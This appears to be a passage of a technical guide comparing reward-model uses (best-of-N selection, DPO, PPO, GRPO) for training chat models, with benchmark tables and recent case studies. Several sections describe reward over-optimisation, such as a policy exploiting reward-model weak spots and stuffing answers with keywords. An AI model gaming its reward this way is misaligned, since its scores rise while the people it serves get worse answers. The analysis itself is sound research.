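The code part of Preference Proxy Evaluations contains real examples of both a peak and an immediate decline. Its prompts come from MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python problems. Frick and colleagues plot the reward model's accuracy against the number of programs it chooses from, up to 32, and call the result a best-of-K curve. Gui and colleagues later measured where the curves peak and how far they fall:

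| Reward model | Number of programs at the peak | Accuracy lost between the peak and 32 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-RM-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1 | 17.1 points |

With Eurus, choosing between two programs improves the score slightly, but choosing among more lowers it. The 95% interval for the loss is 1.8 to 10.0 points. Picking a program at random works better than using any of the other three reward models. This is consistent with their accuracy on pairs of programs, where Nemotron did no better than guessing and InternLM2-7B was right only 44% of the time.

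Such failures were uncommon among the 13 reward models that Gui and colleagues examined on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 pairs of model and task, all in coding, wrong answers were more common among the top-scoring eighth of answers than among all answers. These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the policy. Averaged over the five tasks, InternLM2-7B's accuracy fell 2.7 points from its peak when it chose among Llama 3 8B's answers, but 10.3 points when it chose among Claude 3 Haiku's. A developer should therefore plot the curve for the policy that will write the answers.

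### Setting N

If the developer can label a pool of answers, the safest method is to choose N on half of the prompts and check it on the other half. Gui and colleagues did this only where the first half gave a warning, and used all 32 answers otherwise. Compared with always using 32, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points across the six problematic ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, so a curve that has risen and clearly begun to fall will not rise again. The result does not establish whether a curve still rising at the largest N tested will later fall.

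Yano and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels. After sampling at least 32 answers, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops sampling if it has passed the estimated N*. This improved accuracy on problems where sampling more answers had lowered it, but it relies on correct answers scoring higher on average.

Another approach is to lower uncertain scores. Fang and colleagues trained reward models that predict both a score and its uncertainty. Choosing answers by the score minus a multiple of the uncertainty led to answers that the gold judge rated higher. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also scores answers pessimistically, but uses a single existing reward model without retraining it.

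No program can label cover letters as right or wrong, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended requests to future work. The developer therefore needs people, or a gold judge unrelated to the reward model, to find the value of N beyond which the selected answers get worse.

### Win rates on chat benchmarks

Recent studies of best-of-N mostly report accuracy on checkable problems, scores from a gold judge, or comparisons between selection methods. These results don't show how many points best-of-N adds to a policy's AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard win rate, which is the number a developer would want.

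Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B answer RewardBench's prompts, which include some from AlpacaEval. Two reward models each selected one of its answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared the two selections. Both reward models had trained on ordinary preference data, and one had also trained on the researchers' artificial pairs.

| N | New reward model wins | Ordinary one wins | Ties | Win rate of the new one |
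|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 59.7% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |

The win rate rises with N, but only because there are fewer ties. With four answers to choose from, the two reward models probably often pick the same one. Excluding ties, the new reward model wins about two thirds of comparisons at every N. The experiment shows that a better reward model makes better selections, but it doesn't measure how much either one improves on a single answer from Gemma.

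Snorkel AI's AlpacaEval entry used best-of-16 sampling, but Snorkel had also trained the policy with help from a reward model, so the entry's win rate combines the effects of training and selection. To separate them, a developer can run the benchmark twice on the same pool of answers, once with a random answer to each prompt and once with the answer the reward model scored highest.

An entry like this should not be compared with entries that give one answer per prompt. Its win rate measures the policy combined with a reward model and 16 times as much sampling. Someone who downloads the policy alone gets its ordinary answers, and a competitor could probably raise its own win rate in the same way. If the reward model and the judge both score long answers higher, selection also raises the win rate by picking the longest of the 16. A fair comparison uses the same N and the same reward model for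 every policy, or one answer per prompt for all of them.

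## Training the chat model on a reward model's scores

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy has to generate extra answers for every request. With training, the developer does the extra computation beforehand. The trained policy then writes a single answer, which should resemble the ones the reward model would have picked. The developer can have the reward model label pairs of answers in advance and train on those fixed pairs, or have it score new answers throughout training.

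### Training on labelled pairs with DPO

The usual method for fixed pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. The policy writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and can then switch the reward model off. Training adjusts the policy to minimise this loss:

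$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected}\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that trains reward models, but an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the frozen copy's. This score comes from the standard training objective. The policy that maximises it multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and by a factor that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's.

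At the start of training the policy equals the frozen copy, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy becomes 148 times as likely to write cover letter A, the chosen one, and 148 times less likely to write letter B. The two log-ratios are then 5 and −5, so m is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Over a 300-token letter, a factor of 148 changes each token's probability by less than 2% on average. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen letter becomes less likely, as long as the rejected letter becomes less likely by a larger factor.

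The pairs also go out of date, because they contain the mistakes of the policy that generated them, and a trained policy makes different ones. Some developers therefore repeat the process, using the updated policy to generate new answers and the reward model to label them. Snorkel AI's 2024 Mistral model went through three such rounds, according to its model card, with five answers per prompt and PairRM as the reward model. Training raised its raw AlpacaEval win rate from 14.7% to 30.2%, and best-of-16 selection then raised it to 34.9%.

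### Scoring fresh answers with PPO or GRPO

In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the policy before the next round. The algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse the answer was than expected. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

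PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets its expectation from a second network, the critic, which learns during training to predict the reward from any point in an answer. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does without the critic and compares each score with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four cover letters, and a scalar reward model scores them 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 1.27.

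| Letter | Score | Difference from mean | GRPO advantage | Rank-based advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | +1.5 | +1.18 | +2.00 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.39 | +0.67 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| D | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.57 | −2.00 |

Every token in a letter gets that letter's advantage, so a clumsy sentence in letter A becomes more likely along with the rest. Only repetition over many prompts separates the good habits from the bad. To keep any one update small, PPO and GRPO both use a clipped objective for each token:

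$$\min\big(w_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here w_t is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability beyond 1.2 times its original value no longer increases the objective.

Dividing by the standard deviation hides how far apart the scores were. Scores of 1.25, 1.15, 1.10 and 0.90 would give the same four advantages, although the differences are a tenth as large and may be mostly noise. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used a language model as the judge and dropped the division when training its policy to search the web. In two runs that differed only in whether they used the division, the run without it had a higher pass rate at every check (55.8–64.8%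 against 49.7–58.7%).

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, instead keep only the ranking. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them, as in the last column of the table. They argue that training on preferences teaches a reward model which answer is better but not by how much. On chat prompts, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the rank-based version reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 175. Its answers at that point won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO policy's. Part of this speed may come from bigger updates, since rank-based advantages are larger. For groups of eight, their average square is 1.7 times GRPO's.

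The choice between the common algorithms seems to matter less. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, trained two policies with the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Algorithm | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| PPO | 35.6% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 36.3% | 34.9% |
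| GSPO | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| RLOO | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| GRPO with smoothed rewards | 42.9% | 37.6% |

GSPO is a version of GRPO that uses the probability of the whole answer instead of individual tokens. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The four standard algorithms score within 1 point of each other on Qwen and within about 2 on Llama, but Qwen gained only roughly 2 points from training, while Llama gained 13.

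The last row shows the researchers' own method, which pulls the scores of similar answers towards each other. Similarity is based on the reward model's internal representation of each answer, just before the layer that outputs the score. When the researchers shuffled these representations among the answers, the result was worse than plain GRPO. The representations therefore seem to contain information that the scalar score loses, at least for this one reward model.

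### Answers per prompt, KL penalty, length and stopping

Developers commonly sample eight answers per prompt for GRPO. A larger group gives a more reliable average score but takes more compute, which adds up with every round. For DPO, they often sample five.

With DPO, the developer must also decide which answer to reject. Frick and colleagues rejected one of random rank, whereas Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, rejected the lowest-scoring of five. Using the lowest-scoring answer makes the labels more reliable. If scores and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, the top-scoring answer of five is truly better than the lowest-scoring one about 87% of the time, and better than a random one of the other four about 75% of the time. But the lowest-scoring answer may have an obvious flaw, such as breaking off mid-sentence, and a policy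 that rarely makes that mistake learns little from the pair.

The KL penalty is often very small. Jiang and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.01. In reinforcement learning, Li, Fu and Guo used a coefficient of 0.01, and StepFun used 0.001 in the final stage of training *Step 3.5 Flash*. A coefficient of 0.001 reduces the reward by only 0.014 points for an answer that has become a million times as likely. Such a small penalty can still affect a whole run. In the web-search training for Rufus-Air, the entropy of the policy's word choice, a measure of its randomness, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without a penalty and to 0.94 with a coefficient of 0.001.

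The KL penalty doesn't stop answers from growing, so length needs separate attention. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, answers from the policy trained on a scalar reward model kept getting longer. A developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward, as Chang and colleagues did, or build it into the reward model's output, as StepFun did. Neither approach removes a bias towards headings or bold text, which would need its own penalty.

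Most runs in these studies are short. Several last 100 steps, and Jiang and colleagues made a single pass through 10,000 prompts. Longer training can make answers worse while the reward keeps rising, so the training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. It is safer to have people, or a gold judge unrelated to the reward model, compare saved versions of the policy on held-out prompts.

### Rufus-Air

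Rufus-Air, which Amazon published in September 2026, is one of the most fully documented recent examples. It is built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 9 million examples, then used reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. They trained it on a reward model's scores last because they considered those scores the easiest to exploit and wanted to keep that stage short.

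They included it because the policy's final answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked those answers for harmful or incoherent content.

The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. For prompts, the team considered three public preference datasets. They removed examples with empty or otherwise broken answers and had the reward model score the rest:

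| Dataset | Examples left | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 / 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 / 73 |

On average, the reward model scored the chosen answers above the rejected ones in all three datasets, but not all three were good for training. HelpSteer3 has the widest gap between chosen and rejected answers, yet when the policy trained on its prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The researchers attribute this to the prompts' complexity, which made the policy's new answers hard to score reliably. Prompts with many explicit constraints failed for a similar reason. That fits the RewardBench 2 results, where Skywork's leading model, a different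 model from the same family as the one used here, was weak on precise instructions.

The final training prompts came from HH-RLHF, a set of mostly short conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. Training on the unfiltered version had damaged coding and instruction following, so only the 75,815 prompts that passed the filter were used. The chat model generated new answers to these prompts, the reward model scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the chat model. The chat model was not trained on the dataset's own answers or preference labels.

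The reward was the raw score with a linear length penalty, which lowers the score of an overlong answer only if that score is positive. Which answers are penalized therefore depends on the zero point, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would make the penalty apply to many more overlong answers. A developer who uses this rule with another reward model should first check whether the policy's typical scores are above or below zero.

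Chang and colleagues released the policy from iteration 29 as Rufus-Air. These are the results before and after this last stage:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

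The gain in creative writing is large, especially since the training prompts were mostly short and not chosen for creative writing. But GLM-4.5-Air, which the base model's developer trained, scored higher than Rufus-Air in that category, with 60.3% in the same tests.

These win rates are hard to compare with others on the same benchmark. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which is not one of the default judges, and Chang and colleagues name the March 2023 GPT-4 as the opponent. That may be a mistake, because the default opponents for v2.0 are much newer and the scores look low against such an old model. The before-and-after comparison is unaffected if both policies faced the same opponent and judge.

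### Monitoring training on the benchmark's own prompts

Every five steps, Chang and colleagues had the policy answer Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts, which it did not train on, and recorded the reward model's scores. They describe these scores as an external diagnostic, not as their rule for choosing iteration 29.

Even so, this kind of monitoring can inflate the final win rate. If a developer picks the version that scores highest on the benchmark's prompts, its score will partly reflect luck on those prompts. With 500 hard prompts and a win rate near 89%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the luckiest of ten equally good versions would score about 2 points too high. With 250 creative prompts and a win rate near 53%, the luckiest of ten would score about 5 points too high.

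Those figures apply when the developer chooses by the judge's win rate and luck is independent between versions. For Rufus-Air, the developers monitored the reward model's score, and all versions answered the same prompts, so any effect of selection was probably smaller. Selection alone could not explain the 14-point gain in creative writing, and it probably explains little of the 6-point gain on hard prompts.

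A developer might also use the same 750 prompts to choose the dataset, the length penalty and the learning rate. Each choice fits the recipe a little more closely to those prompts, so the benchmark gradually becomes part of the development data. Developers can avoid this by monitoring on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another.

Another risk is that the training data contains benchmark prompts. Chang and colleagues searched their fine-tuning data for prompts from more than a dozen benchmarks, but Arena-Hard is not on their list. A leaked Arena-Hard prompt would help the policy less than a leaked mathematics problem, because there is no answer to memorise, but training on it could still raise the policy's score.

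This monitoring also cannot detect over-optimisation, because the monitored score comes from the reward model used to train the policy. If the score rises on new prompts, what the policy has learned carries over to other requests, including any tricks that raise the score without improving the responses.

### Step 3.5 Flash and the fixed reference

*Step 3.5 Flash* uses an estimated win rate against a fixed reference answer as the reward, which, unlike a raw score, has an upper limit. Raising an answer's margin over the reference from 0 to 1 increases the win rate from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases the win rate only from 95% to 98%. Once an answer already beats the reference, the policy therefore gains little extra reward from pushing its score to an extreme, where scoring errors are most likely.

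GRPO would undo much of this. If all the answers in a group had win rates between 95% and 98%, dividing by their standard deviation would make those small differences count as much as large ones. StepFun trains with a critic, as PPO does, so the ceiling should keep most of its effect. The company replaced PPO's clipping with a filter that discards tokens and whole answers whose probabilities differ too much between the training software and the text-generating software.

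StepFun built the reward model by fine-tuning its own chat model to judge, then training it further on preference pairs. A second model checked the reward model's reasoning and reduced the reward when a correct verdict was based on faulty logic. In tests over 200 training steps on an internal model, adding this check raised scores on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

A fixed reference needs replacing occasionally, because once nearly all of the policy's answers beat it easily, the rewards cluster near 1 and a good answer scores about the same as an excellent one.

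### Scalar, rubric and reference-based rewards compared

A fair comparison of reward designs changes only the reward. Jiang and colleagues ran such a comparison in January 2026, training several policies on the same 10,000 prompts. The scalar reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. For the rubric reward, GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria.

Their own design rewards similarity to reference answers and doesn't run a language model during training. Beforehand, GPT-4o-mini wrote three reference answers per prompt and picked out their keywords, which make up about 15% of the text. The content reward measures how many keywords the policy's answer contains in the right order:

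$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{\text{length of the longest shared keyword sequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword sequence}}$$

If a reference letter contains "bookkeeping", "Excel", "reconciliation" and "deadlines" in that order, and the policy's letter contains all but "Excel", the reward is 3/4. The full method averages this reward over several key points, using the best-matching reference for each. Short programs compute a second reward by checking length, paragraphs and formatting against a reference, and the total reward is the average of the two.

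GPT-4.1-mini judged the results. AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled, and each figure is the average of three training runs:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B Base, AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 7B Base, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 34.3% | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Random rewards | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Imitating 10,000 answers | 31.2% | 46.9% | 30.0% | 53.2% |
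| Imitating 100,000 answers | 33.1% | 51.0% | 32.3% | 52.0% |
| DPO | 32.0% | 48.1% | – | – |
| Rubric reward | 31.1% | 48.5% | 31.6% | 52.7% |
| Scalar reward | 32.5% | 50.7% | 32.8% | 53.5% |
| Reference-based reward | 36.7% | 52.3% | 33.6% | 54.9% |

The reference-based reward did best, and the scalar reward beat the rubric by up to about 2 points. But most of the improvement on Arena-Hard came from fine-tuning Llama to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, which raised its score from 34.3% to 46.9%. The scalar reward added less than 4 points to that. If a study reports only the scores before and after training, readers may credit the reward model with a gain that ordinary fine-tuning would also have produced.

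The reference-based reward also had access to three finished answers to every prompt, while the scalar reward model received only the policy's own answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, checked the rubrics and chose the DPO pairs, and the judge came from the same company. Similar preferences in the two models may have helped the three designs that used GPT-4o-mini. The reference-based reward's small lead on Arena-Hard is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on it writes better letters.

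The reference-based reward has a clearer advantage in training speed. It made each training step 0.7% slower than random rewards did, compared with 6.1% for the rubric reward and 8.3% for the scalar reward model. Preparing the references and checks cost about $21.

A small change to a reward can ruin the result. Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordered keyword match with a count of the keywords present. The policy learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible, and the AlpacaEval win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 23.7% to 10.3%.

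### Different rubrics on three policies

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang et al., July 2026) tests each criterion on pairs of answers. To compare rubrics, Yang and colleagues trained three policies with GRPO on real users' prompts from WildChat. GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. A "simple rubric" is one whose criteria a language model wrote in one attempt.

| Policy | Benchmark | Untrained | Simple rubric | Tested rubric |
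|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 16.7% | 18.8% | 20.6% |
| | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 27.6% | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 29.1% | 31.9% | 38.5% |
| | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 53.4% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 40.2% | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 72.2% | 73.6% | 74.8% |

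Testing the criteria helped all three policies. In three of the six rows, its gain over the simple rubric was larger than the simple rubric's gain over no training. The strongest policy improved least. Longer answers account for much of Qwen 2.5 7B's gain on AlpacaEval, where its raw win rate rose by 19 points, from 27.8% to 47.1%, while its length-controlled rate rose by 9. Rubrics can encourage longer answers, because these have more chances to meet every criterion.

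### Generative reward models with and without human critiques

Wang and colleagues compared two generative reward models that differ in how they learned to judge. One had trained only on whether its verdicts were right, and the other had also learned from human critiques. Each trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 100 GRPO steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. Both reward models are pairwise, so the researchers ran a double-elimination tournament within each group, in which an answer drops out only after its second loss. Four judges then compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard v2.0:

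| Judge | Critique-trained wins | Verdict-only wins | Ties | Win rate of the critique-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% | 58.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% | 52.7% |

All four judges favour the same policy, but the advantage Wang and colleagues measured is four times as large with Gemini as with Kimi. With 750 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the Kimi and Qwen results could be due to chance. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the result.

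However, both policies were weak. Before training, the DeepSeek model scored 3.4% on Arena-Hard v2.0. Selecting the best of eight answers with the critique-trained reward model raised that to 4.6%. A reward model that helps such a weak policy may help a strong one less.

Li and colleagues included Wang and colleagues' method in a similar comparison for EnGRICH in October 2026. They trained four generative reward models from Gemma 3 12B and used each to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps, again on HelpSteer3 prompts:

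| Reward model's training | IFEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 84.8 | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| Consistency with human reasons (RC-GRPO) | 83.6 | 40.2% | 18.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 84.1 | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8% | 21.4% |

In this experiment, Wang and colleagues' method beat training on verdicts alone by half a point on two of the benchmarks and otherwise did no better. The two experiments used different reward models and policies, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the advantage found in the first evidently doesn't appear everywhere. EnGRICH did best on all three benchmarks and was the only method that did not lower the IFEval score. On creative writing, training with any of the four reward models produced most of the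 available gain. The 2-point differences between the reward models are well within the margin of error, since there were only 250 creative prompts.

Absolute scores are not comparable across these studies. Before any further training, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 37.1% on Arena-Hard in Jiang and colleagues' tests, 45.7% in Li, Fu and Guo's, and 51.9% in Yang and colleagues'. Those differences are larger than most of the gains from training.

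### The high-scoring open models of 2024

In 2024, two openly available models made this kind of training well known. Meng, Xia and Chen developed SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not need a frozen copy of the policy. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so a long answer gets no advantage from length alone, and it requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. For their best model, they sampled answers from Gemma 2 9B and used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst for each prompt. The trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval and a win rate of 59.1% on Arena-Hard.

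In October 2024, NVIDIA released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which it made by training Llama 3.1 70B on scores from its own 70-billion-parameter reward model, using REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. The resulting chat model scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 55.7% for the original Llama, and had a length-controlled win rate of 57.6% on AlpacaEval. At its release, it scored higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both benchmarks.

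On Arena-Hard, small models now reach such scores without special effort. Qwen3 4B had a raw score of 73.0% before Yang and colleagues trained it, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 81% in Lushtaku and colleagues' runs. The comparison is rough because the judges differ from those used in 2024, but both models are far smaller than Nemotron.

SimPO's 2024 score of 72.4% on AlpacaEval still looks exceptional, since the best policy in the 2026 comparisons above reached 44.0%. Taken literally, SimPO's score means that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, would prefer a 9-billion-parameter model's answers to its own almost three times out of four if the answers were equally long. That model scored much lower on Arena-Hard, which suggests that part of the gain was specific to AlpacaEval.

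ArmoRM, the reward model behind that result, is also outdated. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it scored 69.0% on RewardBench 2, against 79.1% for Skywork's 2024 model of the same size. On WPB, a test of preferences between pieces of writing, it scored 45.0%, which is worse than guessing. A developer repeating the SimPO recipe for cover letters today should therefore use the same method with a different reward model.

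## Whether test accuracy predicts the trained model's win rate

ArmoRM does poorly on newer offline tests, yet SimPO used it to train a policy with an exceptionally high AlpacaEval win rate. That single case could be luck. Testing whether a better offline score usually leads to a better policy requires training a policy with each of several reward models and comparing the results, which is expensive. A few groups have done this since 2024, mostly with small policies. Most of them measured the outcome with a gold judge or a set of graded tasks, while Frick and colleagues used public votes.

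### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, each on pairs labelled by a different reward model. The prompts, candidate answers and training settings were the same for all nine. For six days in September 2024, Arena matched the trained copies against each other and against three unmodified Llama models, without naming any of them. Users cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model.

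The last two columns of this table show each reward model's accuracy on the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the researchers' own offline test.

| Reward model used in training | Policy's Arena rating | 95% interval | Votes predicted | Right-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 60% |
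| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 61% |
| *None (untrained policy)* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 61% |

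The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the best one to the worst about 56% of the time. This difference is modest but not trivial, since training with Athene-RM-70B closed 38 of the 50 points between the 8-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 1228 in the same vote. Four of the reward models produced no gain, and ArmoRM's 11 points could be chance. Larger reward models did not always train better policies either. Nemotron, the largest, trained the lowest-rated policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version did much better than its 20-billion-parameter one.

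Style control reduces the lead of the Athene-RM-70B policy over the untrained one only from 38 points to 32 and leaves the policies' order almost the same, so the better policies did not score higher simply by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings better than the other measures Frick and colleagues tested. The correlation between the two columns in the table is about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene models, which share a developer and take the top two places in both columns. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only about 0.3.

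The researchers got a correlation of up to 0.80 by giving more weight to the categories of prompts in which a reward model did worst. They say this works because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot, even if the reward model's average is good. This is plausible, but they compared dozens of combinations of measure and category with the same nine ratings, so the best one would probably do less well on a new set of reward models.

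PPE also tests how well reward models rank whole chat models, but this did not help predict the trained model's win rate. Of the nine reward models, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model came closest to the voters' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Yet it predicted the fewest individual votes correctly, and the chat model trained with it was no better than the untrained one. Errors that cancel out when a reward model ranks whole models still end up in the preference pairs used for training.

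RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the trained models' ratings. Skywork's two reward models had some of the highest scores at the time, and neither improved the policy. Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the result shows only that differences near the top of that test had stopped being useful, not that a low score is an advantage.

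This is still the most direct evidence on how test scores relate to human preferences, but it covers only one small policy and reward models from 2024 or earlier. The policy was also trained on fixed DPO pairs, so the reward model never scored answers the policy wrote after training began. This gave the policy little opportunity to learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### RewardBench 2 predicts selection better than training

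Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in both uses. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that Ai2 had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the selected answers' average result on seven tasks.

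Six of those seven tasks test mathematics, code, factual questions and other problems with checkable answers. Only AlpacaEval 2 produces a win rate. The correlation also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, so part of the 0.87 correlation comes from telling bad ones from good ones, which is easier than choosing between two good ones.

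For training, the researchers ran PPO on the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models they had trained. They measured the average score on nine tasks from Tulu 3's own evaluation suite, which again is not a win rate. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
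| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The two result columns use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

RewardBench 2 identified the reward models that were bad enough to harm the policy or limit its improvement. Among the nine decent ones in the first row, the score made no difference. Their scores span 19 points, but the trained policies are all within 1.2 points of each other, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

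The three reward models in the last row, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest test scores and made the best selections from 16 answers, but training with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the well-matched reward models. One of the three had trained on the same preference data as several reward models in the first row, so its different starting model alone seems to have reduced the improvement by 3 or 4 points. Repeating the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty did not eliminate the difference.

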